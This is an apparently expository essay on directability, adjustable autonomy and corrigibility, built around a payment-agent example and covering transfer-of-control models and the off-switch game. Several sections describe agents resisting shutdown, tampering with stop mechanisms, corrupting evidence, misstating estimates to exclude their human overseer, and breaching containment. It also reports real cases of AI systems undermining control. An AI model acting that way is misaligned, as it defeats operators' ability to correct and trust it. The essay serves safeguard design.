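# Directability and adjustable autonomy for AI systems that may resist intervention

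## What it means to redirect automation, and what changes if it may resist

Directability and adjustable autonomy are terms from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Both apply when a machine is doing a job by itself and someone wants to change how it does the job or take the job back. Researchers developed the terms with cockpits and office software in mind, where the machine might break down or confuse its users but had no means of working against them. AI agents may have such means. These programs plan and carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, using tools such as e-mail or a bank connection.

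Suppose a company has such an agent pay its suppliers. Each morning the agent reads the new invoices, matches them to orders, and prepares and sends the transfers, while a clerk in the accounts department monitors it. The clerk is the operator and the agent is the automation. One day the clerk notices a transfer to a supplier whose bank details changed overnight, and cancels it. This is an override, an operator's act that replaces or cancels what the automation is doing. Later the agent reaches an invoice that matches no order and leaves the decision to the clerk, who settles it and returns the rest of the batch to the agent. These are two handoffs, since a handoff is any passing of decision-making control between operator and automation, in either direction. The clerk can also make a milder change, such as telling the agent to pay the small suppliers first this week. The agent then does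 the same work in a different order.

### Directability and adjustable autonomy

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, objected to the habit of blaming "human error" whenever people and machines together perform badly. Many such joint systems, they argued, work at all only because people improvise around machines that are uncommunicative and uncooperative. They wanted designers to build in two properties from the start. Observability lets users see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability lets them redirect it fluently when they see a need to step in. "Fluently" is a real demand. If the clerk's only option is to shut the agent down and pay every invoice by hand, the company has a stop button and very little directability. ("Uncooperative" does not seem to mean hostile here: the remedy was better design.)

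By 2004, human-factors researchers had made directability a requirement for everyone who takes part in joint work. The term came to mean one party's capacity to change what another party is doing as conditions and priorities change. This capacity is mutual, so an agent directs the clerk when it asks for a missing order number and gets it. The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) keeps this mutual sense.

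Adjustable autonomy concerns who decides, rather than what the machine does, which is the concern of directability. The share of decisions the machine makes by itself can change while it runs. The payment agent might settle invoices under 500 euros alone and pass on the rest, until the clerk lowers the limit to zero for the end of the quarter. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a version in which the agent varies its own autonomy and transfers control to other parties, typically its human users, in key situations. The National Academies call automation "adaptable" if a person changes its level and "adaptive" if the level changes automatically. With a cooperative agent, a designer can choose between them based on workload. If the agent may not cooperate, the choice affects safety, because an agent that sets its own level also controls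 when the clerk gets to decide.

Scerri and colleagues formalize the problem. An agent *A* has a role *ρ* in a joint activity *α*. The role requires a decision *d*, which any member of a set *E* of people and agents (usually including *A*) can make. Constraints tie the role to the roles of others, for instance by requiring everyone to arrive at a meeting at the same time. The agent can transfer control over *d* to someone in *E*, or it can ask for a change in the constraints, such as a later meeting. It should choose the actions that maximize the team's expected utility.

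This set-up assumes that each team member works cooperatively on the joint activity and that none holds on to control for its own ends. The agent still has no guarantee of when an answer will come or how good it will be. A communication channel may fail, and if the agent transfers control by e-mail, it may not know whether anyone read the message.

### The Basic Compact

Human-factors researchers describe that premise more fully as the Basic Compact, an agreement, often tacit, to work together, keep coordination from breaking down, and signal before dropping out. They list it first among four requirements for joint activity. The others are that the parties can predict one another, can direct one another, and maintain common ground, meaning their shared knowledge and beliefs about the work.

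The compact commits the parties to align their goals to some degree, but not to have the same goals. Each driver on a motorway wants to get home safely, and traffic flows because each gives up small advantages. Likewise, an agent scored on how many invoices it clears has to hold a batch when the clerk asks, even though this lowers its score. The parties also have to keep renewing the agreement by acknowledging messages and repairing misunderstandings when they notice them.

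A party that intends to leave the agreement must say so. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may have good reason to break the usual rules, and turns on the hazard lights so that others stop expecting the driver to follow them. The researchers wanted machines to likewise signal when they were unable or unwilling to participate fully, but doubted that any automation then available or foreseeable could fully enter into such an agreement.

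The compact allows for a party that is unwilling to cooperate, provided that it makes this known. It fails when a party has stopped cooperating but still signals that it is part of the team. For example, the clerk presses "cancel" and the screen shows "cancelled", but the money leaves anyway. The compact would not help in that case, but some of the tools that researchers proposed in 2004 still would, such as policies that limit an agent's behaviour without its cooperation.

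### The new requirement: no tampering

A much larger group of researchers drew up the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) after a scientific exchange that Singapore organised in May 2026. They added a companion report on managing the risks of agents, and one of its ten principles is interruptibility. This means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and "the agent cannot tamper with these mechanisms".

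Most of this would have been familiar in 2004. Redirecting an agent is directability in the old sense, and pausing and stopping are blunter forms of it. Reversing goes somewhat further because it means undoing what the agent has already done. Bengio and colleagues assign this to whoever controls the execution environment. To reverse a payment, for example, the company may need the bank's help. All four are possible with a cooperative agent that has good controls.

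The clause about tampering has no counterpart in the 2004 definition of directability. That definition describes a capacity to change another party's actions, and the other party's willingness to go along comes from the compact. Under the Singapore principle, the operator no longer depends on that willingness.

Bengio and colleagues advise developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system. They find the same idea in existing company and government rules. Huawei, for example, forbids agents on its HarmonyOS operating system from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a process.

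*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running machines, explains why such a place exists. An AI model by itself only produces output. If someone asks it to send an e-mail, it emits a request, and a separate program that holds the e-mail account carries the request out. That program is conventional software, so people can halt it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. The payments office could therefore have two cancel buttons that look the same to the clerk but work differently. One sends the agent a message and relies on the agent to obey it, while the other withdraws the agent's access to the bank.

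The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but Perez finds that provisions of this kind rarely settle who may stop the system, what counts as a safe state, or how to handle resistance and evasion. Stopping a system at one point may also leave its activity running elsewhere. If an agent has already passed a transfer to a payment service, cutting off the agent's bank access will not stop the transfer.

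### Fault, misunderstanding and resistance

Suppose the clerk cancels a transfer and the money goes out anyway. The override may have failed because of a fault, a misunderstanding or resistance by the system.

A fault means that some part did not work. For example, the connection dropped, or the cancellation sat in a queue until the bank had settled the payment. Engineers usually respond by duplicating the part. If each of two channels fails once in a hundred attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in ten thousand.

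Misunderstandings can happen even when every part works. The clerk may ask the agent to cancel "the Meyer payment", and the agent cancels the payment to a different Meyer. Or the clerk may believe the agent is waiting for approval when it is in a mode that sends transfers automatically. Airline pilots have had similar trouble with the most advanced flight-deck automation, which has left them wondering what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. Clearer displays help, and so does a confirmation that names the payee and the amount.

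A system resists when it acts to prevent an override from taking effect. Perez contrasts this with older machinery. A braking train keeps moving only because of momentum, and a chemical reaction continues only because of thermodynamics, but a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. Law has long dealt with people who cheat their overseers. In Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests, for example, managers and engineers were behind the scheme, and the cars ran as programmed.

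The usual remedies are much less effective against a system that resists. The figure of one in ten thousand assumes that the two channels fail independently, which is no longer true when a single system is acting to disable both. A confirmation message can be trusted only as far as whatever produces it, and Perez warns that an agent can corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. The clerk may be unable to tell the three cases apart. A cancel button at the bank deals with many faults as well as with resistance, but it does not help if the clerk picked the wrong Meyer.

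An override can also succeed when it should fail. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger posing as its owner told it to. A control that the agent cannot interfere with therefore also needs a way to check who is using it.

### What people have seen so far

There is evidence that current AI systems sometimes act against their limits. Bengio and colleagues report that in certain scenarios, AI systems have used what ability they have to undermine control, for instance to avoid being replaced. They report that this ability is still insufficient for a loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 models the company was testing got past the controls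 meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

The July incident was a breach of confinement, which is not quite the same as defying a person's order to stop. Hugging Face detected and halted the intrusion without knowing where it came from, as Perez notes, and without needing the agents' cooperation.

Perez reads the experiments as proof that resistance is possible, not that it is common, because the dilemmas are stylised, the models often suspect a test, and nobody knows how often systems in ordinary use would resist. In realistic, harmless settings, agents usually fail less overtly, by taking one sensible-looking step after another until they have done something they should not.

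### Designing for resistance without assuming hostility

The clerk cannot know whether this agent would ever resist, and does not need to. People who design safeguards call a system *untrusted* when nobody has established that its intentions are good, so its safety must not depend on them. A *trusted* system, usually a simpler or weaker one, is one that people judge unlikely to work against its operators. "Untrusted" describes what people know about a system and does not imply that it has bad intentions. Similarly, many companies require a second signature on large payments, even when the employee making them has worked there for thirty years.

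The missing knowledge is hard to obtain for AI systems. Bengio and colleagues state that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful behaviour, and that some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw this so often in one recent Claude model that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment.

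Even a low probability of resistance can justify a safeguard. Suppose the company puts the chance that its agent will ever resist a cancellation at one in a thousand, and a successful diversion of funds would cost ten million euros. The expected loss is 10,000 euros, so a safeguard that removes the risk for less than that is worth buying, even if the manager is 99.9 per cent sure that the agent is harmless. The same safeguard helps if an outsider hijacks an otherwise harmless agent.

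Safeguards are sometimes not worth adding, because they delay payments and block legitimate ones. Perez insists on weighing the risk of stopping too much against the risk of stopping too little. An agent that only drafts transfers for the clerk to send needs fewer safeguards than one with its own access to the bank.

The controls in Bengio and colleagues' companion report address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. The report explicitly leaves aside agents that function exactly as their engineers intended but still pursue misaligned goals effectively. The no-tampering clause also applies to such agents, but the report does not claim that present practice meets this requirement.

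The field of AI control designs safeguards meant to hold even if the AI system tries to defeat them. Three of its techniques adapt ordinary ways of intervening. In deferral, a trusted system takes a step in place of the untrusted one. In resampling, the untrusted system tries again when its proposed action looks suspicious. In trusted editing, a trusted system corrects the untrusted system's output before anyone uses it. Similarly, some agent platforms already let human reviewers approve, edit or reject a proposed action. Bengio and colleagues write that more research is needed on how people and weaker, relatively trusted systems can oversee stronger, untrusted ones.

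## How cooperative systems take direction and pass control

Engineers have built several ways for people to redirect a cooperative machine, and one ran for months in a working office. Some of these methods work only if the machine reports honestly on itself, while others work even if it does not cooperate at all.

### Designing a machine that people can direct

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out a method for engineers whose robots or programs work jointly with people. The method starts from interdependence, the relationships that parties rely on to manage their dependencies in joint work. Advice on teamwork usually lists good qualities instead, such as clear roles and effective communication, which an engineer cannot easily turn into a control program or a screen layout. Some dependencies are hard, meaning that the work cannot be done without help, as when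 a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move something heavier. Others are soft, meaning that help improves work that could go ahead without it, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain.

To support these relationships, the design has to meet three requirements. Observability means that each party shows the relevant parts of its status and its knowledge of the task, and that the others can interpret them. Predictability means that each party acts regularly enough for the others to plan around it. Directability means that each party can direct the others, whether through commands, suggestions, or even a warning that is likely to change what someone does. The designer should aim for enough of all three rather than the maximum, since too much information can be as much of a problem as too little.

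The method has three steps, which engineers repeat as the design changes. First, they make a table whose rows break the job into small tasks and list what each task requires, such as sensing an obstacle or deciding where to step. The columns show who could perform each task and who could support the performer, with a colour for each. A performer is green if they can do the task, yellow if they are not fully reliable, orange if they have some of the necessary capacity but not enough, and red if they have none. A supporter is red if they cannot help, orange if the performer needs their help to do the task, yellow if their help makes the work more reliable, and green if it makes the work more efficient. Second, the engineers choose which relationships to support and build something for each. Third, they check how each addition affects the rest of the system, because automating one task can remove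 a view or a pause that another task needed.

An earlier robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive over one. A person could help with that judgement if she saw the obstacle, if the robot reliably asked before going on, and if her answer changed what the robot did. The robot's designer met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

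The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) turns research of this kind into requirements for system developers. It treats directability as something people do to the machine, whereas Johnson and colleagues treat it as mutual. The guide's reason is that people are accountable for how the system performs, so they must be able to stop a process, change its course, switch between levels of autonomy, or override the automation and take manual control. This reason also applies when the machine is not cooperative.

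### The test in the Virtual Robotics Challenge

Johnson and colleagues used their method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over mud, hills and debris, drive a car along a road, and attach a hose to a tap and turn a valve. Teams had five 30-minute runs at each of the three tasks, with a network delay of at least half a second. DARPA also limited bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions. Johnson's team accepted the bandwidth penalty so that its operator could stay closely involved.

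The team added directability to the hose task in stages. At first the engineers automated the grasp with a script, a recorded sequence of movements that the robot replayed. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not detect whether it had gripped the hose, and the operator had no chance to look. The engineers then had the script play one step at a time, with a picture of the next movement. The operator could now see a failure coming, but could only abort and start a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

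During the five hose runs, the team used about ten scripts per run, and only half ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused the scripts nine times a run to check the result and corrected seven actions. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, but the team recovered from all eight failures. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, but the team reports that it would have failed three of the five runs without the option of moving single joints.

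Johnson's team came first with 52 of 60 possible points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34. This ranking is weak evidence for the method, because the teams differed in their software and operators, and Johnson's team had also put a large effort into a reliable walking algorithm. No team entered the same robot with a design produced by a different method. The counts from the hose runs are more informative because they record the times a script went wrong and a person corrected it.

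All these corrections depended on what the robot sent back, because the operator had no other view of the scene. The three-dimensional model on the screen followed the robot's own estimate of its position, and the team's own software generated the preview of each arm movement. This arrangement was good at exposing unintentional errors. When the estimate was off, the virtual hose drifted away from the hose in the sensor data, and the operator dragged it back, which happened 34 times. However, a system that controlled both the sensor data and the model could keep the two in agreement. The corrections also worked only if the robot carried them out. A clerk overseeing an untrusted payment agent would therefore need both the cancel button at the bank and at least one view that the agent cannot alter, such as a statement that the bank sends directly.

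### Policies that work without cooperation

Human-factors researchers had already described a way to direct an agent without its cooperation. In their 2004 account of directability, rules called policies regulate what a system may do while it is running, and people can change these rules without changing the system's code. They can set the limits according to how competent they judge the agent to be in a given situation, and tighten them immediately if it performs badly. Policies also make the agent more predictable, but only in the actions they cover.

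In the payments office, the bank's server might refuse any transfer above 500 euros that the clerk has not approved. At the end of the quarter, the clerk lowers the limit to zero. The server applies the new limit to the agent's next transfer, even if the agent has not been told about the change. If the clerk had instead told the agent to ask about every transfer this week, the rule would have worked only as long as the agent followed it.

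The researchers wanted policies because complex agents were hard to understand and could perform poorly, and they did not discuss agents that resist. But rules that don't depend on an agent's cooperation can apply to agents that resist as well as to confused or badly designed ones, so this part of the team-player programme already fits untrusted systems. Enforcement monitors, which check each action before it takes effect, are one way to apply such rules.

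A policy still depends on several conditions. Every route to the action has to pass through the check, so the limit at the bank achieves little if the agent also holds a company credit card. The wording has to cover what the company is worried about. If the limit applies to single transfers, an agent can pay 2,000 euros in four instalments, which a limit on the daily total would prevent. The check also needs facts that the agent has not supplied. An amount is easy to verify, but a rule that only genuine suppliers get paid does little if the agent maintains the list of suppliers. Finally, the agent must not be able to change the policy or impersonate someone who can.

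A policy that works perfectly can stop the agent from sending a payment, but it still cannot make the agent match invoices carefully or put the small suppliers first. Full directability includes such changes, and for these the clerk still needs an agent that does the work, or someone else to do it.

### Asking, waiting and taking control back

A policy can require a person's approval without specifying what the system should do while that person is unavailable. Scerri and colleagues studied this problem in Electric Elves, a system of software agents that served a research group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and bid for presentation slots on the user's behalf. Its most common and most difficult task was deciding whether the user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user's own estimate was usually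 better than Friday's, but the user might not answer, and colleagues had to wait in the meantime.

The first version of Friday learned from its users by recording a dozen features of each situation and the action the user preferred. It used these records to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. It also asked users whether they wanted it to make such decisions alone in future, and used their answers to build a second tree that determined when to hand a decision to the user. After handing over a decision, Friday waited indefinitely, so the researchers added a five-minute limit, after which it acted by itself.

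Performance improved, but when the system ran around the clock it made some dramatic mistakes. One user's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples, and it also volunteered the user for a presentation he did not want to give. Another user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose. A Friday agent also postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. These agents were not resisting anyone, but they took decisions back from people without weighing how bad their own decisions might be.

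The researchers replaced this rule with transfer-of-control strategies, which are sequences of steps planned in advance. In their notation, H means handing the decision to the human, A means letting the agent decide, and D means changing the arrangements with the rest of the team, for instance by delaying the meeting. D has a downside but allows more time for the decision. Under the strategy ADAH, the agent first tries to decide alone. If it cannot do so in time, perhaps because its computer is busy with other work, it delays the meeting and tries again. If it still cannot decide, it hands the decision to the user and waits. The sequence stops as soon as whoever has control decides.

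The five-minute rule is also a strategy, written H(5)A. In the researchers' model, it does well if the agent's decision is about as good as the user's, and very badly if the user's decision is ten times as good as the agent's. This explains why the same rule worked for some meetings and caused serious problems for others.

### The value of asking

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each one, its average value once every possible reply time has been weighted by its probability. In its basic form the calculation is

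EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) · [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

Here *P(t)* is the probability density of a reply at time *t*. *EQ(t)* is the expected quality of a decision made then by whoever has control, including the expected loss from mistakes. *W(t)* is the team's loss from waiting until then. If control changes hands during the strategy, the integral splits into one piece for each holder. A delay adds a fixed loss and returns the waiting loss to its value at an earlier time.

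Suppose the payment agent finds an invoice that matches no order. The clerk's decision would be worth 10 and the agent's 6, in whatever units the company uses. Each minute of waiting reduces the value by 0.5, and the clerk takes five minutes on average to reply. Because this loss per minute is constant, only the average reply time matters, and the value of asking is 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. This is more than 6, so the agent passes control to the clerk. If the agent rates its own decision at 8, however, it keeps control.

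The agent could get the same result by misstating any of the other numbers. The value of asking falls to 5.5 if the agent puts the average reply time at nine minutes, or the loss from waiting at 0.9 a minute, or the value of the clerk's decision at 8. In each case asking looks worse than the agent's own decision, which is valued at 6, although nothing in the office has changed.

Time limits are equally sensitive. Suppose the chance that the clerk replies in the next minute stays the same however long the question has been waiting. With a five-minute limit, the agent then takes the decision back about 37 per cent of the time, and the value of asking drops from 7.5 to about 6.95. Scerri and colleagues prove a general result that explains the drop: the agent should take control back only if the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the difference in quality between the two decisions. Here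 the further wait costs 2.5 on average and the difference is 4, so the clerk should keep control for as long as it takes. If the agent rates itself at 8, the difference shrinks to 2, and under this rule it would take the decision back at once.

In Electric Elves, waiting did more harm with each minute, and most of the best strategies ended with the agent deciding. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the modeled value was −277 for asking and waiting forever, 14.8 for deciding alone, and 41.9 for asking first and then deciding. Letting the agent decide in the end is sensible when it is cooperative, but it would also give an untrusted agent the decision whenever the person is slow to respond.

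Scerri and colleagues state that the agent chooses the best strategy if its designer has correct models of how well each party decides and how quickly each replies. In Electric Elves, the researchers used their own estimates, such as average reply times of five minutes at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days for a request to give a presentation. When they increased the expected reply time in an experiment, Friday consulted its user in fewer situations, and beyond a certain point it decided everything alone. The change was fairly abrupt because the user's decision was often only slightly better than Friday's. A modest exaggeration of the reply time could therefore exclude the user.

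If the agent is untrusted, the estimates have to come from outside it. The company could take reply times from its mail server and have someone in the accounts department grade a sample of the agent's earlier decisions. The comparison should also run outside the agent, since an agent that correctly calculates 7.5 against 6 can still ignore the result. Even then, the agent may be able to influence what the company measures. If it sends its questions at lunchtime, even an accurate log will make the clerk seem slower than usual. And the clerk's decision is worth 10 only if the agent gives the clerk the true facts.

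### How Friday chose, and what users could forbid

The formula values one strategy at a time, but Friday also had to react as the user moved about and the meeting drew closer. The researchers therefore modelled the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for choosing a series of actions with uncertain results. Each state records who has control, whether a reply has come, what time it is, and details such as the user's location. The agent can pass control, delay the meeting or wait. Each action leads to other states with certain probabilities and brings a penalty or a reward. An algorithm works backwards through the possible futures to find the best action in every state. The model for a single meeting had about 2,800 states.

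In one resulting plan, Friday asks the user, waits if they don't answer, and later delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own. The researchers penalized repeated delays increasingly heavily and in effect ruled out a fourth, so that Friday could no longer postpone a meeting 50 times.

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of these delays on their own. After the change to the new method, none of the four dramatic mistakes happened again. The remaining errors were typically small, such as handing a decision over a few minutes too early. This was a before-and-after comparison in one research group that included the system's designers, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would have worked for other people. Some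 users also adjusted to their agents by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

Some users wanted firmer guarantees, so the researchers let them set constraints that forbade or required a situation or an action. Several users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Another constraint stopped Friday from acting alone five minutes before a meeting. Forbidding a situation meant that the probability of ever reaching it had to be zero, so the planning algorithm also had to rule out earlier steps that might lead to it. Together, ten constraints from different users removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the model. The researchers proved that their algorithm finds the best plan that respects the constraints.

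These constraints resemble policies, but they apply inside the agent's own planner. The proof shows that the planner will not choose a forbidden step if it works as written. It gives no protection if the agent can rewrite the planner, disregard the finished plan, or record a false time or location. If the company wants no transfer above 500 euros, a constraint only makes the agent take that limit into account when it plans, whereas the bank can block a larger transfer.

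Most prohibitions can be enforced outside the agent in this way, but requirements are harder to enforce there. The bank can hold a large transfer and notify the clerk without relying on the agent to ask. But if the agent is supposed to ask the clerk about every doubtful invoice and leaves one out, the bank receives no transfer to hold. To catch the omission, someone has to compare the incoming invoices with the agent's questions.

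### The dispute over levels of automation

Electric Elves adjusts one decision at a time. A much older approach describes the whole division of work by its level of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine does. At a low level, the payment agent might only collect information for the clerk. At a middle level, it proposes transfers and the clerk approves them. At a high level, it sends them and reports afterwards. Adjustable autonomy then means moving between these levels.

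The National Academies describe a long debate over whether such scales are useful. Critics, including Bradshaw, a co-author of *Coactive Design*, call them unscientific and of little use. They also object that the scales fix who does what and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Johnson and colleagues make a related argument that only dividing up tasks can hide the need for the coordination that makes joint work possible. It is also hard to predict how changing the machine's share of the work will affect everything else. In the robot competition, neither the operator nor the robot could position the hand with complete reliability. The team allowed either to do it and let each help the other, an arrangement that a single level of autonomy describes poorly.

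Kaber and Endsley defended the scales with four replies. Levels define "semi-autonomous" precisely by setting out the ways a person and a machine can share control of a function. They let researchers systematically study effects on workload, performance and people's awareness of the situation, with links to cognitive theory. Levels can change over time and often do. Designers have to decide how much to automate anyway.

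The National Academies side with the defenders and consider the criticisms refuted. That seems right for the charge of rigidity, since a level can change from one minute to the next. Research using the scales has also found, for example, that more automation improves performance while all is well but tends to leave people less able to step in when it fails. The criticism about coordination is harder to dismiss, because a level can specify that the agent proposes and the clerk approves without specifying what the clerk must see to approve sensibly. The National Academies themselves call later work by Johnson and colleagues on this problem promising.

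Both sides assume that the machine stays at the level people give it. If it might not, "the agent proposes and the clerk approves" describes the office accurately only if the bank rejects transfers the clerk hasn't approved. The level is then a set of permissions that the agent cannot extend. A crude scale has an advantage here, because a few broad permissions are easier to enforce than a close working relationship.

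Levels also do not specify how detailed the person's instructions must be, which the National Academies treat separately as granularity of control. The operator's role can range from controlling every step to only naming a goal. Playbook control lies in between. The operator picks from prepared behaviours, called plays, and can restrict the details or leave them to the machine. Experiments found that this reduces workload, even in situations that the plays were not designed for, but it may also make people less aware of what the machine is doing.

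A goal such as "keep the suppliers happy" lets an untrusted agent decide nearly everything. A play such as "pay all approved invoices under 500 euros that fall due this week" lets it decide much less, and someone in the accounts department can later check the payments against the instruction. The National Academies also list this as a possible benefit of plays, since a play can serve as a contract for evaluating performance. However, they reported in 2022 that nobody had yet combined plays with more advanced AI, particularly deep learning.

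### Interventions ordered by mental effort

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, ranks the ways people step in by how much mental effort they take, whereas levels of automation rank the machine's share of the work. He reserves "intervention" for a temporary change that covers a limited period or a single case, after which the system returns to normal operation. This excludes emergency stops, which shut the process down, and reconfigurations, which change the system permanently.

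Herrmann's example is the brake assistant in lorries. Cars that join a motorway close in front of a lorry can trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers turn the assistant off and later forget to turn it back on. An intervention button would pause the assistant for a set time and then signal that it was working again. Herrmann distinguishes six levels, for machines under continuous control and for decisions about individual cases.

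| Level | What the person does | Example from continuous control | Example from case decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pauses the process or rejects a decision for now | Pause automatic parking until some children have passed | Delay one order of goods until a storm is over |
| 2 | Takes over detailed control or changes one decision | Drive by hand past a construction site | Enter special requirements during an emergency |
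| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for a while | Lower the speed on a scenic road | Stop treating certain goods as a priority |
| 4 | Changes settings to find out what happens | Raise an alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was necessary | Avoid a route to see whether deliveries get faster |
| 5 | Changes settings for a future period or future cases | Reduce garden watering for some days | Delay a type of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
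| 6 | Changes several connected processes or cases | Postpone several household machines until the sun is out | Hold an order for a court ruling although other deliveries depend on it |

Herrmann derived the order from action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people set goals, plan and use feedback. The more planning an intervention requires, the higher its level. He did not test the order in experiments, and he found individual examples of intervention controls but no complete interface to study. The table is therefore most useful as a checklist of what operators may want to do.

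An intervention that takes little mental effort may still rely heavily on the agent. A level 1 rejection or pause is secure if the bank carries it out, but not if it depends on the agent. At level 3, the clerk might lower a threshold inside the agent and would then have to trust the agent to apply it. Exploration at level 4 has a further weakness, because an agent that notices the trial can behave well until it ends.

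Herrmann's system also stays active in the background during an intervention. It can record what the person does, explain the decision they are overriding, and suggest changes to itself, which he thinks experts should review before they take effect. These functions are useful in a cooperative system, but they would give a resisting system a record of when and why people step in, and a chance to argue against each override as it happens.

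Ending an intervention needs similar care. Herrmann allows either the person or the system to end one, and suggests that designers might let the system do so if the intervention could lead to danger. This is a reasonable precaution for a brake assistant with a forgetful driver. But an untrusted payment agent with the same power could cancel the clerk's override by classifying it as dangerous, so the clerk or a timer that the agent cannot access would have to trigger the return to normal operation.

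## Why a system might accept or resist being overridden

A bank server that rejects unapproved transfers works whatever the payment agent's goals are. The company would depend less on the server if the agent's goals gave it nothing to gain by resisting the clerk, and several groups of researchers have tried to design such goals.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain in *Corrigibility* why such goals need to be designed. They consider an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Under almost any way of scoring outcomes, this agent scores more if it keeps running. For example, an agent that earns points for paying invoices earns none after a shutdown, so it has a reason to prevent one, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike the person shutting it down. It has a similar reason to stop people from changing its goals. Soares and colleagues call an agent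 corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction. A corrigible agent lets people alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and ensures that any new agents it creates behave the same way.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a goal that would give an agent a reason to leave its off switch working. Their agent tries to maximize a person's utility but is unsure what that person wants. It moves first and can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off. The action is worth *U* to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows *U*, but the agent knows only how probable its possible values are.

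Suppose the action is a transfer to a supplier whose bank details changed overnight. The transfer is worth +10 if the new details are genuine, which the agent gives a probability of 0.6, and −10 if they belong to a fraudster, which it gives a probability of 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent waits for a clerk who knows whether the details are genuine, the transfer goes ahead only when they are, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

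The proof generalizes this. A rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting always yields the larger of *U* and 0, written max(*U*, 0). This is never less than *U* and never less than 0. Its average therefore cannot be less than the average of *U* or less than 0:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the agent's best alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the agent thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. This holds even if the agent is nearly certain that the action is good, because a rational person would then almost always allow it.

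The person's choice has to depend on *U*. If the switch went off at random, regardless of *U*, waiting would yield a mixture of *U* and 0, which never exceeds the larger of the two.

### How confidence erodes deference

Real clerks make mistakes, so suppose the clerk decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether or not the details are genuine. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*, which is more than the value of acting, 2, only if *e* is below 0.4. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that the details are genuine, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the limit falls to 0.05. A clerk who is wrong one time in ten would therefore be worth waiting for in the first case but not in the second.

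| Agent's probability that the transfer is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect clerk | Highest error rate at which waiting still wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.001 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent waits only if it expects the clerk to be wrong less often than it would be by going ahead. The limit on the clerk's error rate is therefore the agent's estimate of the chance that the transfer is bad. An agent that is certain the transfer is good would defer only to a clerk who never makes mistakes.

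The calculation works the same way whether or not the confidence is justified. A fraudster who sends a convincing letter could raise the agent's estimate from 0.6 to 0.95, and the agent would then bypass the clerk just when it most needs a second opinion.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general condition for an agent whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The gain from waiting is

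Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and *π*′ is its slope, which measures how strongly approval responds to value. *P*(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The agent has more reason to wait for the person when it is uncertain and the person has good judgement, and less when it has a strong opinion. For example, it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the driverless car taking them to preschool, because the car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler has poor judgement.

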